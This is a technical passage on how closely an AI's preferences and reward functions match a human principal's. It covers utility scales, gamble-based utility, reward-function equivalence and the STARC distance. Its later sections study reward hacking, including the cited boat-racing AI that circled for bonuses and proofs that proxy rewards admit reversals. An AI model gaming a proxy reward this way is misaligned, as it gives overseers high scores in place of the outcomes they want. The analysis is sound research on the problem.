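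Benchmarks for reward models have begun to test ties directly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. One part of the score checks that every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, which is strict preservation for a ranking with two tiers. The other part checks that the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

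That second check is less strict than requiring the reward model to copy the tie. Suppose a reward model gives red 5 points, green 4.8 and brown, which is not in the rainbow, 2. It passes both checks, although it breaks the tie between red and green. If green got 2.1 instead, the order would be the same but the second check would fail. Malik and colleagues want training to push a language model toward correct answers more strongly than toward one favorite among them. The second check deals with the loss of variety without requiring exact ties, but it depends on the sizes of the score differences as well as the ranking.

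The reward model with the best overall score in their published results got 81.2 out of 100 on these prompts, and the best result among the leading models was 90.6. Training data sometimes made a large difference. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues built on one version of the language model Qwen, the best one trained on one preference dataset scored 62.4, the best one trained on another scored 56.0, and the best one trained on both scored 87.6. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the benchmark's tie prompts because they do not fit its evaluation, and tests only on prompts with one correct response and three wrong ones.

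In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked human annotators to judge which of two responses was better or whether they tied, across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Their Bradley–Terry reward model agreed with the annotators on 73.68% of pairs when ties were excluded and 65.36% when they were included. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 76.66% to 66.54%, and the average over all the models tested fell from 67.29% to 56.68%. Some of this decline is expected because a third possible answer lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 33%.

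A model that gives each response a single score almost never gives two responses the same one. Jin and colleagues therefore count a pair as tied if the scores differ by less than a threshold, chosen to maximize the model's accuracy. Choosing it this way makes the score-based models look somewhat better than they are. The threshold also gives them the same kind of preferences as Luce's coffee drinker. With a threshold of 1, a response scoring 2.2 ties with responses scoring 3 and 1.4, but the response scoring 3 is strictly preferred to the one scoring 1.4.

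## Sharing strength of preference, not only order

An AI can rank the four options exactly as the principal does and still make a choice she would object to. Suppose her utilities for the direct train, the train with a change, the coach and no trip are 10, 9, 9 and 0, and the AI's are 10, 1, 1 and 0. Both give the ranking direct ≻ change ~ coach ≻ no trip, so the AI satisfies all four conditions, including order embedding.

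Suppose the direct train is full, but its waiting list offers a 50% chance of a seat. The train with a change has sold out, and the last place on the coach will be gone by the time the waiting list clears. For both the principal and the AI, the waiting list has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The principal would take the coach, which is worth 9 to her. The AI values the coach at only 1, so it joins the waiting list, leaving her with a 50% chance of no trip. They would disagree in this way whenever the chance of a seat was between 10% and 90%.

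Cases like this are the main reason to think that an AI must share the strength of a principal's preferences as well as their order. Her preference for the coach over no trip is nine times as strong as her preference for the direct train over the coach. For the AI, the second preference is nine times as strong as the first. But her ranking of the journeys determines only the order of her utilities, so "nine times as strong" must get its meaning from something else.

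### What the numbers on a scale mean

Psychologists had the same difficulty with sensations. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure sensations. Stevens (1946) recounts in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that its members debated for seven years and finished as divided as they began. One member argued that a law relating the intensity of a sensation to its stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it meant to add sensations. Stevens replied that there are several kinds of measurement, each supporting different conclusions.

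*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) defines this precisely. Measurement starts with a set of things and an observable relation between them, such as one weight being lighter than another. A scale assigns numbers to the things so that the relation holds between them exactly when a chosen relation holds between their numbers. When both relations are orders, the scale is an order embedding into the numbers. Two things may get the same number, as tied journeys do, or as rods of equal length do in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

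Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe two basic problems for any such theory. One is to show that a suitable assignment of numbers exists. The other is to find how far a second assignment could differ from the first and still represent the same relation. The answer to the second problem gives the type of scale:

| Type of scale | Permitted changes to the numbers | Example | A statement that becomes meaningful |
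|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabeling | numbers on football shirts | these are two different players |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | hardness of minerals by scratch test | x is harder than y |
| Interval | multiply by a positive number and add a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit | today's rise was twice yesterday's |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive number | mass | x is twice as heavy as y |
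| Absolute | none | counting | seven people are in the room |

A scale's type depends on which relation the numbers represent, so the numbers alone don't determine it. Scratching minerals against one another gives only an ordinal scale of hardness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that other tests, such as the Brinell and Vickers tests, measure it on a ratio scale.

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if no permitted change to the numbers can alter whether it is true. In their example, one day has a high of 100°F and the next a high of 110°F. The ratio of the two highs is 1.10 in Fahrenheit, but in Celsius the highs are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. Saying that one day was 1.10 times as hot as the other is therefore meaningless unless one names the scale. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. If the highs on three days are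 60, 79 and 99°F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

If the principal's utilities are on an interval scale, it is meaningful to say that one of her preferences is nine times as strong as another, but not that the direct train is 10/9 as good as the coach, because adding 10 to every utility changes that ratio to 20/19. If her utilities are only ordinal, neither statement is meaningful, and the coach can't be meaningfully compared with the waiting list. The coach's utility is above the average of the other two outcomes when the numbers are 10, 9 and 0, and below it when they are 10, 1 and 0, yet both sets represent the same order.

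Stevens pointed out that, in general, an increasing relabeling never changes which item is at the median of a set of data but can change which item is at the mean. He conceded that psychologists often got useful results by averaging ordinal scores, but warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. In the journey example, one step is nine times the other. Expected utility is also an average, so an AI that uses it on the principal's behalf needs to know her utilities up to a positive affine transformation, which the order of the journeys doesn't determine.

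### Utilities from gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained an interval scale by asking the agent to rank more things. Their agent ranks gambles (the lotteries of their theorem), and a sure outcome counts as a gamble with probability 1. If the ranking satisfies their four axioms, with continuity in its usual form, the theorem has two parts:

- Existence: some function u on the outcomes gives p ≽ q exactly when the expected value of u under p is at least its expected value under q.
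- Uniqueness: another function v does the same if and only if v = a·u + b for some constants a and b, with a > 0.

The proof that Li formalized also shows how to measure utility. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome x is the probability α at which the agent is indifferent between having x for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability α and the worst otherwise. Continuity ensures that such a probability exists, and it is unique because independence makes a higher chance of the best outcome always preferable. In the journey example, the coach has a utility of 0.9 on the principal's scale and 0.1 on the AI's.

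Independence also explains why the agent ranks every gamble by its expected utility. It lets us replace each outcome in a gamble with the best-or-worst gamble that the agent finds equally good. For the principal, an even chance of the coach or no trip then becomes a 45% chance of the direct train and a 55% chance of no trip. Any gamble reduces this way to a single probability of the best outcome, which equals the gamble's expected utility.

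Li illustrates uniqueness with a traveler whose utilities are 1 for Paris, 0.7 for Rome and 0 for a remote village. Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 gives 5, 3.8 and 1, which represent the same preferences. Li mistakenly prints 3.5 for Rome, which would mean the traveler would give up Rome for a 62.5% chance of Paris, with the village otherwise, instead of a 70% chance.

Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, point out that the uniqueness part of the theorem applies only to functions whose expected values represent the ranking. Without that requirement, any strictly increasing function of expected utility, such as its exponential, ranks the gambles just as well. They therefore call u "relatively cardinal", meaning that it is unique up to a positive affine transformation once one has chosen the expected-utility format. After the war, economists argued at length over whether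 the theorem had revived the measurable utility that their predecessors had given up, and Baccelli and Mongin attribute much of the argument to a failure to notice this condition. The axioms concern only which of two gambles the agent ranks higher, not how strongly the agent prefers it.

### Utilities from comparing differences

Asking people is a more direct way to learn how strong their preferences are. In an example from Baccelli and Mongin, a person prefers hot chocolate to coffee more intensely than they prefer tea to herbal tea. The economist Vilfredo Pareto considered such comparisons in 1909 but thought them too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange took them up again in 1934, and two years later the mathematician Franz Alt stated axioms under which they yield a cardinal utility function. R. G. D. Allen objected in 1935 that no act of choice could express such a comparison, so the only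 evidence for it would be introspection or asking people about their experiences.

Baccelli and Mongin call the doctrine behind Allen's objection ordinalism and separate it into three claims: utility functions only represent preferences, preferences only put options in order, and choices only reveal that order. Lange and his followers gave up the second claim and kept the other two. On Baccelli and Mongin's reading, Suppes also gave up the third and looked for choices that would reveal preference differences.

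Suppes and Zinnes start from a relation among four options a, b, c and d, which holds when the difference between a and b is no greater than the difference between c and d. They list seven axioms that together give an interval scale. One of them is demanding, since it requires an option midway between any two. Without it, the comparisons may not determine the utilities closely enough for an interval scale. Suppose a principal gives four options the utilities 1, 2, 4 and 8, and an AI gives them 1, 2, 5 and 15. Suppes and Zinnes use these numbers to show that a change of scale can keep all the differences in order without being affine. The principal and the AI agree on every comparison of differences, such as whether the step from the second option to the third is larger than the step from the first to the second. But they can still disagree about gambles. Suppose they can have either the third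 option for certain or a gamble with a 35% chance of the fourth option and a 65% chance of the first. The principal takes the sure option, because it is worth 4 to her and the gamble is worth only 3.45. The AI takes the gamble, because it values the gamble at 5.9 and the sure option at 5.

Choices can give evidence about differences even without gambles. Suppes and Zinnes suggest measuring how much a person will pay to exchange one option for another, or how often the person picks one over the other when the choice is repeated. The Bradley–Terry model takes the second approach. Its probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so they determine the scores up to an added constant. It is less clear whether such scores measure strength of preference. Almost anyone will pick eleven dollars over ten every time, although only a dollar is at stake, and the same person may hesitate for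 days between two jobs that would lead to very different lives.

The nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner made a similar assumption when he counted just noticeable differences as equal steps of sensation. For the coffee drinker who notices half a cube of sugar, Fechner's method would count every half cube as an equal loss. Luce and Suppes object that Fechner offered no empirical grounds for treating the steps as equal. Baccelli, writing alone, questions the broader assumption, shared by economists and measurement theorists, that utility differences must be taken as given unless risk, choice over time or some similar structure supplies them.

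### Intensity and attitude to risk

The two routes can give different answers for the same person. Suppose one principal considers the coach nearly as good as the direct train. Another puts the coach exactly halfway between the direct train and no trip. Direct comparison gives her values of 10 for the train, 5 for the coach and 0 for no trip, but she is so cautious that she would join the waiting list only if the chance of a seat were above 90%. Using gambles gives both principals utilities of 10, 9 and 0. The 9 reflects how much the first principal likes the coach, but for the second it partly reflects her dislike of risk.

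Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, points out that the theory leaves out any pleasure or displeasure in the act of gambling itself, and thinks that people have often misinterpreted the utilities it defines. The axioms rule out some such attitudes. If an agent prefers the direct train to the coach, then by independence it must also prefer a 99% chance of the direct train and a 1% chance of the coach to the coach for certain. Someone who hated suspense enough to refuse that gamble would have no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. By contrast, the second principal's caution leads her to accept some gambles and refuse others in a pattern that fits the axioms, so nothing in her choices between gambles distinguishes her from the first.

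Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *'Cardinal Utility' and Risky Choice*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for the two kinds of utility to agree up to a positive affine transformation. A simple test for disagreement is to find an option that the person places midway between two others in direct comparison, and ask whether she is indifferent between it and an even gamble on the other two. The two utilities disagree for the cautious principal, who much prefers the coach to an even chance of the direct train or no trip.

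An AI that chooses on her behalf under uncertainty should use the utilities from gambles. If it averaged the cautious principal's directly measured values, even accurate ones, it would join a waiting list with a 60% chance of a seat, since 6 is more than 5. She would refuse, since 6 is less than 9. An AI with the right utilities for gambles will choose well for both principals without learning why each of them prefers the coach. Directly measured intensity could matter for other purposes, such as deciding whose wishes should give way when people disagree, although that would also require a common unit between them.

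### Agreement on every gamble

If the AI needs the principal's ranking of gambles, the four conditions on rankings can apply to gambles instead of journeys. They are much more demanding for gambles.

Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes, that the principal and the AI both rank all gambles over them by expected utility, and that the principal is not indifferent to everything. If the AI's ranking of gambles satisfies weak preservation, strict preservation or no reversal, then

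u_A = a·u_H + b, with a ≥ 0.

Weak and strict preservation each exclude reversals, so it is enough to prove this assuming only that there are no reversals. Let B be the principal's best outcome and W her worst. Rescale her utilities so that u_H(B) = 1 and u_H(W) = 0, which doesn't change her ranking of gambles. Take any outcome x, write p for u_H(x), and let g be the gamble that gives B with probability p and W otherwise. Her expected utility from g is p, so she is indifferent between x and g.

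The AI must be indifferent between them too. Suppose it strictly preferred x. Replacing x by W with a small probability ε makes it slightly worse for the principal, and replacing g by B with the same probability makes it slightly better. She now strictly prefers the altered g, by ε. A small change in probabilities makes only a small change in the AI's expected utilities, so if ε is small enough, the AI still strictly prefers the altered x, which is a reversal. If the AI strictly preferred g instead, exchanging B and W in the argument would produce a reversal in the other direction.

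So the AI's utility for x equals its expected utility for g:

u_A(x) = p·u_A(B) + (1 − p)·u_A(W) = u_A(W) + [u_A(B) − u_A(W)]·u_H(x).

This has the required form, with b = u_A(W) and a = u_A(B) − u_A(W), and the same constants work for every x. The constant a cannot be negative, because the AI would then strictly prefer W to B, the reverse of the principal's preference. Undoing the rescaling changes a and b but not the sign of a.

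If a = 0, the AI is indifferent among all gambles. If a > 0, it ranks every gamble exactly as the principal does. Strict preservation excludes the first case, and the other two conditions allow both. So among rankings of gambles by expected utility, only two avoid reversals, the same two satisfy weak preservation, and one satisfies strict preservation, against twelve, four and three when the AI ranked only the journeys. (The same reasoning has a counterpart for policies.)

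The AI with utilities of 10, 1, 1 and 0 now fails every condition, because it reverses the principal's preference between the sure coach and the even chance on the waiting list.

The result also removes most of the AI's freedom to break ties. Suppose the AI's utilities equal the principal's except that it gives the coach 9.1 instead of 9, because of the coach company's booking page. This does her no harm when the AI chooses among the journeys themselves. But suppose a ticket for the train with a change comes with a 5% chance of a free upgrade to the direct train. That ticket is worth 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 10 = 9.05 to both of them, so she prefers it to the coach and the AI prefers the coach. An AI could avoid this by using its own taste only when two gambles have exactly the same expected utility for her. It would then satisfy strict preservation but violate continuity, because it would rank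 the coach above the train with a change, yet any chance of losing the coach and getting no trip, however small, would reverse that ranking. Its preferences, like those of the traveler who considers cheapness only to break ties in comfort, therefore cannot be described by expected utility.

Small departures do only a little harm, though. If each of the AI's utilities is within ε of the principal's once they are on the same scale, the gamble it picks from any menu gives her an expected utility at most 2ε below the best available, because the AI can overrate its pick by at most ε and underrate her favorite by at most ε. With the coach at 9.1, ε is 0.1, so her loss cannot exceed 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Her loss in this example is always below 0.1, because the AI switches to the train once the chance of an upgrade passes 10%.

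The gambles in a test determine how much agreement it can establish. If every waiting list in a trial offers at least a 95% chance of a seat, both the principal and the AI with utilities of 10, 1, 1 and 0 will join all of them. Their disagreement would show only on a list with odds between 10% and 90%. The proof needs gambles with nearly equal expected utilities, and comparing these shows most precisely where the coach falls on each agent's utility scale.

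Defining shared preferences by order still allows us to require that an AI share the strength of a principal's preferences. The two agree on cardinal utility, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, when they rank gambles in the same order. Direct comparisons of differences are also rankings, but of changes from one option to another instead of the options themselves. People who disagree about whether order is enough may be thinking of different sets of options.

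### If the principal does not maximize expected utility

Many people rank gambles in ways that no utility function can explain. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the early 1950s. In its usual form, people first choose between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, with nothing otherwise. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. With expected utility, the first choice requires

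0.11·u(1 million) > 0.10·u(5 million) + 0.01·u(nothing),

and the second requires the opposite inequality.

An AI that maximizes expected utility can't share both of these preferences. It can avoid reversing either one only by being indifferent in both choices. If a principal has enough preferences of this kind, such an AI must either reverse some of them or be indifferent to everything.

One response is that the principal has made a mistake and would withdraw one of her choices if she saw how they conflict, so the AI should share the ranking she would then settle on. But not everyone agrees that she has made a mistake. As Fishburn describes, experiments after Allais found persistent and systematic violations of expected utility, and theorists proposed several alternatives as standards of good choice, not just as descriptions of behavior. These theories keep many of the attractive implications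 of expected utility while allowing patterns of choice that many people find reasonable. If one of them is right about the principal, an AI that replaces her ranking with the nearest one based on expected utility is overruling her.

Those who reject expected utility can still require the AI to preserve the principal's order over gambles, because none of the four conditions mentions a utility function. But they can no longer conclude that the AI must either copy her ranking or be wholly indifferent. That conclusion can fail even when only the AI departs from expected utility. For example, an AI might rank gambles by the principal's expected utility but treat everything worth 9 or more to her as equally good. This AI satisfies weak preservation, but it neither matches her ranking nor is wholly indifferent. It is indifferent between the direct train and the coach, but prefers an even chance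 of the direct train or no trip to an even chance of the coach or no trip, which violates independence.

Independence also greatly reduces what the AI has to learn. If the principal maximizes expected utility and the AI knows which of the four journeys she likes best and least, it needs only two more numbers to work out her ranking of every gamble over the four. These are the probabilities at which she would just be willing to give up each middle journey for a gamble that gives her the best journey if she wins and the worst if she loses. Without independence, her answers about those two gambles may reveal little about the rest, and the AI may need to ask about many more or find out which other theory her choices follow.

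## Requiring the same ranking of policies

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train AIs to act over many steps. They score each step with a reward function and search for a policy with a high expected total reward. A reward function therefore ranks every policy, including those the AI will never follow. If the principal's preferences also take the form of a reward function, we can use the four conditions to compare the two rankings.

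A policy is a kind of gamble because it gives each possible course of events some probability. An AI that avoids reversals over all gambles must either copy the principal's ranking or be indifferent to everything. A similar result holds for policies, except that the AI can choose only among the gambles its environment offers.

### How rewards rank policies

The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the AI is in a state s, takes an action a, and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The step earns a reward R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. If R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the value of a policy π is

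J(π) = the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Suppose an AI guides a traveler who can be at home, at the station or in the city. From home, it can take her to the station or send her to the city by taxi. From the station, it can put her on the train to the city or take her back home. Arriving by train earns 10, arriving by taxi earns 4, and everything else earns 0. With γ = 0.9, taking the train is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, taking the taxi is worth 4, and going back and forth between home and the station forever is worth 0.

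J(π) can also be computed from visit counts, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. It is the sum of each count multiplied by the expected reward for that state and action. This sum has the same form as an expected utility, with visit counts in place of probabilities and rewards in place of utilities.

Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies alike, which is more demanding than agreeing on the best policy. If the taxi earned 8 instead of 4, the train would still be best, but the ranking would change. A policy that tosses a coin at the start between taking the train and going back and forth forever is worth 4.5, which is more than a taxi worth 4 but less than one worth 8. Someone who only watched the AI take the train could not tell which of the two reward functions it had. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification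 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this ambiguity in inferring reward functions from behavior.

### Changes that leave the ranking intact

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, quote an exact test for equivalence. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

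- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.
- S′-redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state, but keeps the expected reward for each state and action the same.

To see how shaping works, give home a potential of 2, the station 5 and the city 0:

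| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to station | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| Station to city by train | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5 |
| Home to city by taxi | 4 | 4 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 2 |
| Station to home | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 |

The train is now worth 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7, the taxi 2, and going back and forth −2. Each value has fallen by 2, the potential of the traveler's home. This happens for every policy, because the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no policy can affect that.

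Developers use shaping to give an AI earlier hints about what to do, but a careless hint can change the ranking of policies. If the AI got a bonus of 5 for each arrival at the station, taking the train would be worth 14, but going back and forth would be worth about 26.

Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which every state has the same potential. Equivalent reward functions can therefore differ by a positive affine transformation, as utility functions can, but they can also differ in other ways. The shaped reward of 2.5 for reaching the station does not mean that the principal likes stations, because we can learn little about her preferences from individual rewards until we add them up along whole courses of events.

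S′-redistribution depends on the environment in a way that the other two changes do not. Suppose an AI joins a waiting list with a 50% chance of a seat. A reward of 10 for a seat and 0 for no seat has the same expected value as a reward of 5 either way. If the chance rises to 80%, the expected value of the first reward function rises to 8, while the second stays at 5. Two reward functions can therefore be equivalent in one environment and conflict in another.

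### A distance between rankings

Exact equivalence is too much to expect from a reward function learned from data, so Skalse and colleagues also measure how far apart two reward functions are. Comparing the rewards number by number would be misleading, because multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the numbers greatly without changing how they rank policies. Tiny rewards are also numerically close to their negatives, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

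STARC (standardised reward comparison) metrics avoid this by first replacing each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all functions differing only by shaping and S′-redistribution. They then divide each standard version by its size to remove differences in scale, and measure the distance between the results.

One standard version records how much each action gains or loses compared with following some fixed policy. If the fixed policy is to take the train, the original rewards give −5 for the taxi (4 instead of 9). They give −1.9 for returning home from the station, because the traveler then gets 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 instead of 10. The shaped rewards give the same two figures, 2 − 7 = −5 and −3.2 + 0.9 × 7 − 5 = −1.9. Both steps of the train journey get 0 under either set of rewards.

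The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies alike. It also limits how much the principal can lose. Suppose the AI moves from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good by its own reward function. Then

J_H(π₁) − J_H(π₂) ≤ U × (max J_H − min J_H) × d,

where d is the distance between the two reward functions and U is a constant for the environment. There is also a lower bound of the same form, so some such move always costs her at least a fixed multiple of d. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the worst loss to be small.

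Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. One STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimizing the wrong reward function, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier measures. However, in a test with a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the true distance was zero. The estimates still put four altered reward functions in the expected order, from the shaped version to one with every reward negated (1.71), but a developer could not have used them to confirm that two reward functions were equivalent.

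### Hackable and unhackable rewards

In reward hacking, an AI earns a high score by the reward function it trained on while doing badly at what its designers wanted. In one well-known case, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when this is possible. They call the reward function that the AI trains on the proxy, and the one that captures what the designers want the true reward. The two are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ has

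J_H(π) > J_H(π′) and J_A(π′) > J_A(π).

Two reward functions are unhackable if they meet the no-reversal condition on policies, meaning that they never rank two policies in opposite orders. This holds whenever the reward functions are equivalent or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues asked whether there are any other cases.

They also define a stricter relation, called simplification. The proxy is a simplification of the true reward if it keeps every tie, never reverses a strict preference, and turns at least one strict preference into a tie. In the terms used for journeys, the proxy satisfies weak preservation and merges at least two tiers. The true reward is then a refinement of the proxy, because it satisfies strict preservation of the proxy's ranking and breaks at least one of the proxy's ties.

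Their main example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the pair of rewards is unhackable. A plan that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more of the first two rooms, and the other plan can make up at most one room by cleaning the kitchen, so the higher-scoring plan never has a lower true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the principal.

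The unhackable proxy in this example breaks the principal's tie between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen, and it creates a tie between cleaning all three rooms and cleaning all but the kitchen. It is therefore not a simplification. Like the AI that ranked the journeys direct ~ change ≻ coach ≻ no trip, it satisfies neither weak nor strict preservation.

A proxy can also leave out detail. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is a simplification, since any two rooms together are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. Small changes in the true values can therefore make a reasonable proxy unsafe.

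### What happens when policies can be random

So far the robot has followed one of eight fixed plans. If it can also choose between plans at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic with probability one half, and otherwise cleaning nothing, has an expected reward of 0.5 under both reward functions. Always cleaning the kitchen has a reward of 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward function, so the two reward functions rank these policies in opposite orders.

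The same thing happens in every environment. If a pair of reward functions is unhackable and neither function is trivial, then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both, because there are no reversals. An AI can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, and the value of this mixture rises steadily with λ under either reward function.

Any other policy π has the same value as the mixture with some λ = α under the true reward, and the same value as the mixture with some λ = β under the proxy. If α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the mixture with λ = 0.5 is worse than π by the true reward and better by the proxy, which is a reversal. Whenever α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them gives a reversal. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rankings are identical. In the earlier example, the coach corresponds to π and the waiting list to the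 mixture.

This argument requires the AI to remember the result of a coin toss for the rest of the episode. A stationary policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone, can't do that. In a hallway, mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means choosing a direction at random once and keeping to it, whereas a stationary policy with the same odds chooses again at every step.

Skalse and colleagues use visit counts to reach the same conclusion for stationary policies. Value is linear in visit counts, so the policies that tie with a policy π under the true reward lie on a flat surface through π, as do those that tie with it under the proxy. If the two surfaces differ, a small change to π's action probabilities can make it better under one reward and worse under the other, which is a reversal. An unhackable, non-trivial pair must therefore have the same surfaces, and so the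 same ties and the same ranking.

Their Theorem 1 applies to any set of stationary policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy close enough to it. Examples include the set of all stationary policies, the set of policies within a given margin of the best, and the set of policies that take one favored action in each state with at least, say, 99% probability. Considering only good policies, or only nearly predictable ones, therefore doesn't create any new unhackable pairs.

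*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves this result more generally. Unless two measures of a policy's value rank all policies alike or one of them is trivial, some small change to some policy raises its value by one measure and lowers it by the other, which gives a reversal. The two measures can share a reward function, so the proof also covers an AI that has the right reward function but mistaken beliefs about what its actions lead to, like the AI that does not know the train line is closed.

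Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers cannot safely give an AI a reward function for a narrow task and leave out the principal's wider values. A reward function for cleaning an attic gives no weight to anything else, so if the robot can act at random, a slightly higher chance of a clean attic will outweigh any amount of damage that the function leaves out.

### Finite sets of policies

With finitely many policies, there are more possibilities between copying the principal's ranking and being indifferent to every policy. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. This result covers the set of all deterministic policies, which never choose actions at random.

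The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative. By the end, every strict preference has reversed, but each must first pass through a tie. At the first tie, no preference has reversed yet, so the reward function at that point is the required proxy. For example, suppose we lower the cleaning robot's reward for the kitchen from 1. Above 0, the proxy keeps all the principal's strict preferences. At 0, it ties cleaning all three rooms with leaving out the kitchen, and below 0 it ranks leaving out the kitchen higher.

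*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes one necessary correction to the theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, as they do when there are only two policies. A proxy can then only keep the one strict preference, reverse it, or be trivial. The proof works when there are three policies whose visit counts are not on one line.

Simplifications are rarer than unhackable proxies because they must keep every tie between policies. When the true reward is 1 for each room, a proxy that scores rooms separately can keep the ties only by giving all three rooms the same reward. If that reward is positive, the proxy is equivalent to the true reward, and if it is 0, the proxy is trivial, so there is no non-trivial simplification. Theorem 3 gives a general test based on how many ties there are and how varied the tied policies are. If the principal ranks no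 two policies equally and the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, a non-trivial simplification exists.

Theorem 2 offers limited reassurance in practice. Reinforcement learning usually involves some random exploration, and even a little makes Theorem 1 apply again. Theorem 2 also shows only that some unhackable proxy exists, not that a developer is likely to find one.

### Whether the condition is too strict

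Theorem 1 shows that reversals exist, but not that they are large or that training would ever reach them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though a dishwashing robot's failure to solve climate change is not a concern. Policies with a high proxy reward and a low true reward are more worrying, because training selects for high proxy reward.

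The size of the possible loss is often more informative than whether a reversal exists. The table compares three proxies for a principal who gives each room a reward of 1. Its last column shows the most she could lose, in rooms cleaned, when the robot switches to a policy that scores at least as high on the proxy.

| Proxy reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Reversal among the eight fixed plans | Reversal if the robot can act at random | Largest loss |
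|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.99 | no | yes | 0.01 |
| 1, 1, 0 | no | yes | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | yes | yes | 2 |

All three proxies are hackable once the robot can act at random, although the first is nearly perfect. A principal would reasonably accept the first and reject the third, but a yes-or-no definition classifies both as hackable. The STARC bound separates them because it limits how much the principal can lose when the robot switches to a policy that the proxy ranks higher.

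Skalse and colleagues suggested counting only reversals above some size. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for AIs with mistaken beliefs about their environment. It counts a reversal only if the higher-ranked policy leads by more than a margin ε in both rankings. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and for every action the AI's predicted probability of any set of next states is off by at most 0.001. Then no reversal exceeds a margin of 0.1, where total rewards can range from 0 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the guaranteed margin grows to 10, where total rewards can range from 0 to 100. Errors add up over a longer horizon, so beliefs that are safe for short plans can be unsafe for long ones.

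Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a more radical change. They reject unhackability because, they say, only a multiple of the true reward would qualify. This claim overlooks potential shaping and finite sets of policies, but they are right that few real proxies could meet the standard. Their definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reward training. A proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing such a proxy yields less true reward than the base policy.

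In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars help manage traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. Optimizing speed breaks this correlation, and commutes end up worse than under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for visiting different states and actions from the base policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The stronger the correlation, the smaller the penalty can be. In four realistic settings, including language models, this penalty worked better than the usual one on differences in action probabilities.

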